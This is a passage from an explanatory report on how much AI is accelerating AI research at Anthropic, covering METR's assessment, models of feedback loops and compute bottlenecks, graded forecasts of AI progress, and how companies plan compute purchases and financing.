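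METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic had attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, to human research. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of it doing so.

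Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to verify. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the project. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

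Anthropic's August risk report shows why the missing evidence would be useful. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

The public data therefore support some acceleration at Anthropic, but they are almost as consistent with a small acceleration as with a large one. The 80% figure depends on METR's judgement of evidence that few people have seen, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

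### What Cotra infers from the doubled pace

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument goes as follows:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
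2. Better algorithms take both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute is unchanged, progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers therefore need a speed-up of between 2² and 3², or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need a larger speed-up just to keep the doubled pace, perhaps about tenfold.

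A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, including the thinking and the meetings. That would help far more than having ten times the staff, because a larger staff would have to coordinate with one another. Cotra's figure is consistent with the 12-fold speed-up from Anthropic's staff polls, but METR treats those polls as very loose evidence.

Other models convert researchers' speed into overall progress quite differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out Ryan Greenblatt's version, in which

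algorithmic progress ∝ (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

and algorithms account for two-thirds of overall progress. Doubling the overall pace then requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes a speed-up of 5.3. Greenblatt estimates that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. Anthropic's own statement about Mythos Preview implied about 40. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.7 or 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible, and these change 5.3 to 3.7 or 21.

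So Cotra's tenfold figure is a reasonable reading of METR's estimate, but a different exponent would give a very different number. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates that this implies a more than twofold speed-up if the code is as good as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

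Cotra's most dramatic conclusion is that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound depends on how strong the whole feedback loop is.

### Earlier automation without runaway acceleration

Davidson separates the date when AI could take over AI research from what would happen afterwards. METR's findings are strong evidence for an earlier date, because AI was already better at research and improving faster than Davidson had realised. The AI Futures Project drew the same conclusion when it moved its dates to 2027.

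Davidson regards the findings as only moderate evidence for runaway acceleration, in which the loop would keep getting faster with compute held fixed. The first stage of the loop looks much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in model capability brought a large rise in research labour. The second also looks stronger, because extra labour sped up progress without hitting a compute limit, though a limit could still appear later. The last looks a little stronger, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, were easier to get than expected.

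If labour from AI grew less than METR thinks, the acceleration still happened, so the same effort must have produced more progress, which is evidence for a stronger third stage. Davidson still thinks the outcome "could go either way", and is less confident of runaway acceleration than the AI Futures Project. Even without runaway acceleration, full automation of AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, which Davidson thinks is too fast for society to manage.

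### Whether compute for experiments becomes the limit

According to Davidson, some economists hold a strong version of the bottleneck view, in which research can go no faster than its scarcest input allows. On this view, once AI makes labour plentiful, the compute available for experiments limits the speed of research.

Two simple formulas show how much research effort depends on how easily researchers' speed (L) and experiment compute (C) can replace each other. L and C both start at 1. If each can partly make up for a shortage of the other, research effort might be their geometric mean, √(L × C). If they can't replace each other so easily, it might be their harmonic mean, 2 / (1/L + 1/C).

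| Researchers' speed, with compute unchanged | Effort, geometric mean | Effort, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

If research effort is calculated as a harmonic mean, even infinitely fast researchers could only double it. If a third of progress comes from training compute, as in Greenblatt's model, overall progress could then be at most 1.67 times as fast.

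Davidson replies that AI labour has already sped up progress by about that much, which rules out the strongest bottleneck views. This reply holds at METR's central estimate, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI contributes about 1.7, but not at the bottom of METR's range, where AI contributes only about 1.2.

The reply also assumes that only labour grew faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training runs but not in the compute for experiments. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) estimates how much experiment compute could explain. If Anthropic scaled it in step with researchers' speed, Greenblatt's exponents would attribute 55% of the combined effect to labour and 45% to compute. The 80% that METR attributed to AI would then fall to 44%, and compute would account for the other 36%. One Anthropic researcher told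 METR that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

The even scaling is an assumption. Extra chips may get more expensive as a company buys more of them, or the company may have to take them from paying customers. AI would then deserve a larger share of the credit. Anthropic certainly had more compute to allocate. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. These totals don't show how much went to experiments.

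Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is weaker evidence about the feedback loop when compute is fixed, because Anthropic can keep buying chips during that year. It also provides little evidence about algorithms that work only at larger scale, which Davidson considers a possible limit.

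A compute bottleneck can reverse the result of the basic formula. If research effort scales with labour to the power of 0.55, each doubling of software quality makes research only 2^0.55 times as fast, and the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 0.55). At r = 1.25 this factor is 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, instead of 13% less time. Runaway acceleration would require r to be above 1.8. Better research judgement could raise the exponent by getting more out of each experiment, and more efficient models reduce the compute that some experiments need.

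### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Improvements get harder to find, and keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Much of AI's growing contribution may therefore go towards preventing a slowdown.

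A simple calculation puts this estimate in perspective. Suppose each unit of progress from people and added compute lets AI contribute a further fraction g, which leads to another g², and so on. The total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

The loop sustains itself when g reaches 1. If it must become five to ten times stronger to do so, as Naam estimates, g is now 0.1 to 0.2, and AI makes progress 11–25% faster. An AI contribution of 1.7, METR's central estimate, would put g at about 0.4, so the loop would need to be about two and a half times stronger. A contribution of 1.2 would put g at 0.17, within Naam's range. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that the loop has settled down, while AI is still taking over more of the work.

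While g is below 1, AI multiplies the effect of other inputs but doesn't replace them. If growth in compute and staff halved and g stayed at 0.4, progress would also halve. To make up for the loss, g would have to rise to 0.7. Feedback too weak to cause runaway progress could therefore still offset an input slowdown, but only if g kept rising.

Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, seriously challenges that claim, at least for one company. Greenblatt had underestimated the effect too. In *My picture of the present in AI*, earlier in 2026, he guessed that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Naam acknowledges that his forecast could be wrong and asks for better data.

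Another objection is that AI improves fastest on tasks a computer can check, and research may not be one of them. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research has unusually many checkable measures, such as loss on unseen text or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. New methods also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it later worked for many other tasks.

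One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, answers that most of the work lies in defining a measure that a model can't cheat on. Patel points to a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. Much of this improvement came from filtering data and generating synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. That makes this work easier to automate, but it doesn't fully answer Wu's objection, because somebody still has to decide what counts as good data.

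### Evidence that could arrive in 2027

Another year of faster progress would not by itself settle whether AI will speed up its own development, because a company could achieve it by buying more compute. The most useful data would allow a comparison, within one company, of the pace of progress, how much AI speeds up its researchers, and how much compute it uses for experiments.

| If this view is right | Pace of progress by late 2027 |
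|---|---|
| The loop can run away | Keeps rising, even where experiment compute grows no faster than before |
| Compute is the limit | Levels off while researchers' speed keeps rising, and picks up when experiments get more compute |
| The loop is weak | Stays near the current rate or falls back, even with faster researchers and more compute |

Suppose AI raises researchers' speed from 10 to 20 times the original level while compute for experiments stays the same. Before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, overall progress should become about 41% faster in Greenblatt's model, but only 4% faster if research effort follows the harmonic mean. Test scores alone should be enough to detect a 41% speedup, but they may be too noisy to detect a 4% one.

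Companies could also test this by giving similar research teams the same compute budget but different AI models. If the team with the better model made much more progress, compute would not yet be the main limit. Repeating the trial with several budgets would show how quickly that advantage shrinks as compute becomes scarcer.

Some of the necessary data may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI and how the company allocates its compute. The compute data would help test Tadepalli's explanation if they separated experiments from final training runs. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through.

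Similar assessments at OpenAI and Google would show whether Anthropic is unusual. Evaluators should include unreleased models and date each one from when staff could first use it, because a model can speed up research long before the public sees it. Those dates would also show whether the time between generations is shrinking, which is necessary, on Ord's argument, for the most explosive kind of growth.

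## How forecasts have compared with what happened

Many short-term forecasts can now be checked. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had predicted, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts somewhat less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. The underlying data largely support this conclusion for revenue and mathematics. On other tests the results are more mixed, and some forecasts missed because they started from out-of-date figures.

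### Test scores

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity that included questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
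| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

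Forecasts from a survey about 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Test | Score given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
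| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |

Of the five median forecasts, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Forecasters could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. On these five tests, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did, which is good calibration. The FrontierMath median was accurate overall, but the median of forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high.

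The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel forecast scores on the same test less accurately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in summer 2025, when the best AI score was 19%, the median expert predicted 31% by the end of that year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The public's median predictions for the same dates were 27%, 38% and 50%. AI reached 94% in September 2026, though the median expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by 2030.

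Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports predicting 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The first date may be a mistake, because the panel's question covered 2025, 2027 and 2030 but not 2026. The 32% forecast was nine points too low if it was for the end of 2025, and more than 60 points too low if it was for the end of 2026. The 2030 forecast was too slow in either case.

The test also changed in June 2026, when its makers corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The September score therefore isn't strictly comparable with forecasts about the original set. But even if models could not have scored on any of the faulty problems, 41% on the original set would have meant about 70% on the sound ones, and AI would still have improved a great deal in nine months.

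Panellists also underestimated AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% on its hard problems in 2026 and 33% in 2030. Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026 and reports that the actual score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The panel's forecasts that the 80% task time horizon would reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 went out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute opened that survey on 20 April 2026, when the best published figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Todd dates this advance to April. AI had already made almost all the progress that panellists expected by the end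 of the year when some of them answered. Todd's own forecast of six hours, with a range of about five to nine, looked on track in October.

### Revenue and the wider economy

The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the companies had $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% ranges included that figure, the lowest share for any question on which Epoch AI reports ranges.

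Forecasts for 2026 were too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had reached $100 billion by July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the August total at $105 billion, 3.5 times the figure at the start of the year. That total combines two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share.

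Todd's forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue for the end of 2026 may be too high. Revenue took around four months to double after the first quarter. If it doubled again in the four months after August, it would reach $210 billion.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This deserves less credit than an accurate forecast of something new, because large economies rarely change much in 18 months. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that assumed no change did better than individual forecasters.

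More demanding economic forecasts can be checked in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveys 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. In the working paper of the same name, the median respondent in every group expects annual GDP growth of 2.5% by 2030, compared with the 2% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. The median expert on the institute's standing panel expects white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that the earlier trend implies. If AI's effects stay too small to notice, both forecasts will have overstated them.

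### The missed mathematics forecast

Forecasters were furthest from the truth on mathematical research. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In a second survey a year later, the median date was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after the second survey.

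The later forecast's even odds by 2054 imply about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, if the event was equally likely in every year. The panel's experts thought an early solution more likely. In August and September 2025 they gave AI a 10% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, and 20% by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the same panel. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single miss of this kind is only moderate evidence of poor judgement. But AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, so the miss is hard to explain as one lucky result.

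Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new ideas. Some panellists doubted that AI would manage even the first. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted the breakthrough. He made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

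### How *AI 2027* scored

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its writers to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the pace of progress on each measurable quantity relative to the scenario. A score of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took six months to reach that value, which gives a pace of roughly a third.

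| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace at about 65%. This figure depends on how the results are combined. Averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the averages across categories more informative. In July, with more data, they raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

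The task time horizon was hard to grade because the scenario's published graph contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model with the scenario's overall speed. Most of the events described were on schedule. AI agents for everyday errands struggled to find users in 2025, as predicted, while coding agents caught on.

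The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to make the actual dates later.

A grade based on Naam's comparison with workplace data would be far lower. The scenario was fairly accurate about tests and revenue but may have been badly wrong about how much work AI could do reliably.

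### Company leaders and predictions of a slowdown

Todd finds that company leaders' predictions were only a little too optimistic, since events they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. But the AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September and found only one correct. The correct forecast was that AI would win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance in 2022.

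In the four misses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that it would make radiologists obsolete. Five famous predictions are a small and unrepresentative sample, and under a strict pass mark, a forecast that came true a few months late counts the same as one that was completely wrong. The verdict also depends on wording. The website marks Altman's claim as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged as fairly accurate a similar claim in *AI 2027*, that agents would function more like employees in 2025.

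The delays Todd describes are short only because the forecasts covered short periods. If a development predicted to take six months takes 18, the forecast was off by a factor of three, and the same factor would turn three years into nine. Leaders of the top AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of those dates have not passed yet.

Predictions of a slowdown are harder to score, because few give both a date and a number. But in 2025 some panellists gave low forecasts for FrontierMath because they thought the fastest progress was over, and the 2026 scores proved them wrong. Commentators who in August 2025 took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling were also wrong. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* suggests one reason for their mistake. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, its successors could, and later improvements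 were unlikely to feel as dramatic as that change.

The sceptics were right to doubt some narrower predictions about 2025. Early that year, many people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would soon improve AI at messier work. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, describes how that hope faded during the year. Some forecasts of rapid progress on tests also failed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that AI might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025. GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks of a little over two hours.

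Forecasts of a slowdown after 2028 can't be scored yet, and neither can the panel's views on a plateau. In 2025 the panel's experts expected, on average, that 28% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had improved little since the survey.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd attributes many of his errors to having to choose between two trends. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the two.

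Over the 21 months from March 2025 to the end of 2026, the task time horizon would grow eightfold if it doubled every seven months and 38-fold if it doubled every four months. A forecaster who compromises by expecting the average number of doublings would predict 17-fold growth, less than half of what the faster trend produces.

The compromise was reasonable at the time. As late as August 2025, Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and judged that progress was only somewhat faster than before. A forecast halfway between two trends will miss if either continues, but by less than choosing the wrong one would. Todd's more serious mistake was to give too little weight to further acceleration.

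Test scores can also mislead forecasters because they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Todd had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If the odds of a correct answer double every six months from a starting score of 2%, the score is only 7.5% after a year. Extending a straight line through those two points gives about 18% after three years, but the S-shaped curve reaches 57%.

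This mistake explains only part of the FrontierMath miss. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 41% in December. Extending that rise to September 2026 gives about 65% on a straight line and 70% on an S-shaped curve, well short of 94%. The rest of the miss must come from faster progress or the corrected problems. Knowing about the S-shape also didn't guarantee a good forecast. Panellists used it to argue for both high and low scores, because they disagreed about whether 19% was near the bottom of the curve or close to where it would flatten.

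Many forecasters also started from outdated figures. The 2025 survey listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but it had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4. Starting from $6.4 billion, that growth would give almost $22 billion, so the old data account for roughly two-fifths of the error.

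An outdated baseline may have hidden an overestimate of how fast AI use at work would grow. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, below the actual figure of 5.7% that Todd gives. But the survey had told them that the 2024 level was 2%, which researchers later revised to 4.1%. Panellists therefore expected use to double, while on the revised figures it grew by about 40%.

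### How much a short record can show

Most of these forecasts cover less than two years, and many depended on whether the fast trend after 2024 would last. Because it did, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were all likely to be too low. A long list of misses is therefore closer to one or two independent errors than to a dozen. If progress had returned to the older trend, the same forecasters might have looked too optimistic in all three areas.

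A review of forecasts before their target dates will also find more underestimates of progress than overestimates, even if the two are equally common. If AI reaches a level in 2026 that was predicted for 2030, we already know the forecast was too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until its date arrives.

Early verdicts on forecasts can mislead. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that AI time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March Cotra considered that much too conservative. With a month to go, the original forecast looks close. METR's November figure is up to 27 hours, though it comes from a new set of tasks and isn't directly comparable.

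The people who grade these forecasts have a stake in the results. Todd is a panellist grading himself and his rivals, and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped to write Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey. All of them publish results that count against them. Todd, for example, reports that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges and that the other two predicted progress that was much too slow. But the graders decide which predictions to include and how to combine them, and in the grading of *AI 2027* the choice of how to combine them moved the result from about 65% to 84%.

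Accuracy over one year is also a poor guide to who is right about 2040. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Both groups can predict test scores well and still disagree about whether high scores mean that AI is close to replacing people. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy likewise had almost no relationship to beliefs about long-term risks.

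More of that tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

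## How companies, investors and central banks plan for different rates of progress

Companies that build AI have to order chips and data-centre space one to two years before they need them, without knowing how fast demand will grow. In Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, an interview transcript, an Anthropic representative says that a company that buys too much compute goes out of business, while one that buys too little can't serve its customers or keep up with the best models.

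### A worked example

Suppose a company has yearly revenue of $10 billion and savings of $20 billion. Next year customers will want either three or ten times as much of its service. The company must order capacity now, at a cost of 60 cents for every dollar of revenue the capacity can support. The table shows next year's profit in billions of dollars, ignoring other costs and assuming an 80% chance that demand grows tenfold.

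| Capacity ordered | Cost | Profit if demand triples | Profit if demand grows tenfold | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for 3 times the revenue | 18 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Enough for 5 times | 30 | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| Enough for 10 times | 60 | −30 | 40 | 26 |

The largest order has the highest expected profit, but it has a 20% chance of losing $30 billion. The company has only $20 billion, so that loss would cause it to fail, and its creditors would lose the other $10 billion.

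Failure also costs the owners all future profits. If the business would be worth another $200 billion after surviving the year, the largest order is worth 0.8 × (40 + 200) = $192 billion and the middle order is worth 16 + 200 = $216 billion. The middle order is better whenever the largest order's chance of causing failure is above about 9%.

Losing customers to a rival can reverse this result. If turning customers away in a boom would cut the company's later value by more than $30 billion, the largest order would be best again. Executives who believe the leader in 2027 will dominate the industry therefore have a reason to accept a risk of bankruptcy that would otherwise be foolish.

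### How Anthropic sizes its orders

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed how much compute to buy when future revenue is uncertain. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Buying compute to match would mean committing $5 trillion, or $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to only $250 billion by the end of 2027.

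Amodei was more confident about the technology than about the revenue. His hunch was that AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses" would exist within one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after that, or five at the very most. A company could therefore forecast AI's abilities correctly and still not know how much compute to buy.

He also used invented figures to show how a wrong guess affects a company. The company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half of that compute to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, and the other half for research. If demand changes, the compute bill stays the same, but the split between customers and research changes. The first and last rows below apply his ratio of $3 of revenue per $1 of compute used for customers.

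| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

A company that underestimates demand makes large profits but has little compute left for research, while one that overestimates demand loses money but can train stronger models. Profits are therefore a poor guide to technical progress in any single year. This company's revenue can also fall short by up to a third without causing a loss, a cushion that the buyer in the trillion-dollar example doesn't have.

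Anthropic ordered enough computing capacity for strong growth, but not for another full tenfold rise in revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's profit margins gave it a buffer and that its business customers were less fickle than consumers. He suspected that some competitors had never "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking.

Amodei didn't name OpenAI, but its commitments were much larger relative to its revenue. OpenAI's Sam Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025, when annualised revenue was around $20 billion. A few months later OpenAI gave investors a lower figure, about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. That still averages $120 billion a year, more than twice its current annualised revenue.

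Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite planning mistakes in 2026. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, roughly tripling in three months, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Anthropic ran short of compute and rented a data centre from Elon Musk, a competitor. OpenAI's revenue fell below its plan late in the year.

With hindsight, Anthropic should have bought more computing capacity, but its caution wasn't necessarily a mistake. In the worked example, the middle order is the better choice even though there is an 80% chance that the company will later wish it had ordered more. Renting from Musk also made the shortfall less damaging, but companies can do this only while someone else has capacity to spare.

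### Revenue, spending and debt in late 2026

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Latest funding | $81 billion from its public offering in November | Seeking $20 billion, with about $11 billion raised by 6 November |

The revenue figures and OpenAI's fundraising total come from 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business report. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its plan. In October it had hoped to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. It also expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned in January.

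The stall seems to have more to do with OpenAI's products and competitors than with demand for AI. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, although it set records on reasoning tests. 虎嗅 puts GPT-6.2's share of developers' spending at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Google's newest model was gaining customers. Two months is also a short time, and OpenAI's revenue had grown by about 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The figures come from anonymous sources, and annualised revenue has no standard definition. Still, if OpenAI stays at $50 billion, Anthropic would need $175 billion for Todd's forecast of combined revenue at the end of 2026 to come true.

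On 4 December Anthropic's shares were 45% above their offer price, while OpenAI was struggling to complete its funding round even after cutting the target from $30 billion.

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, account for most of the nearly $1 trillion now spent worldwide each year on chips and data centres. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

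Amodei roughly estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that this would triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that capacity would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. If that tripled every year, it would reach about $2.9 trillion in late 2029, so the industry's plans require revenue to keep growing almost as fast as capacity.

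### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

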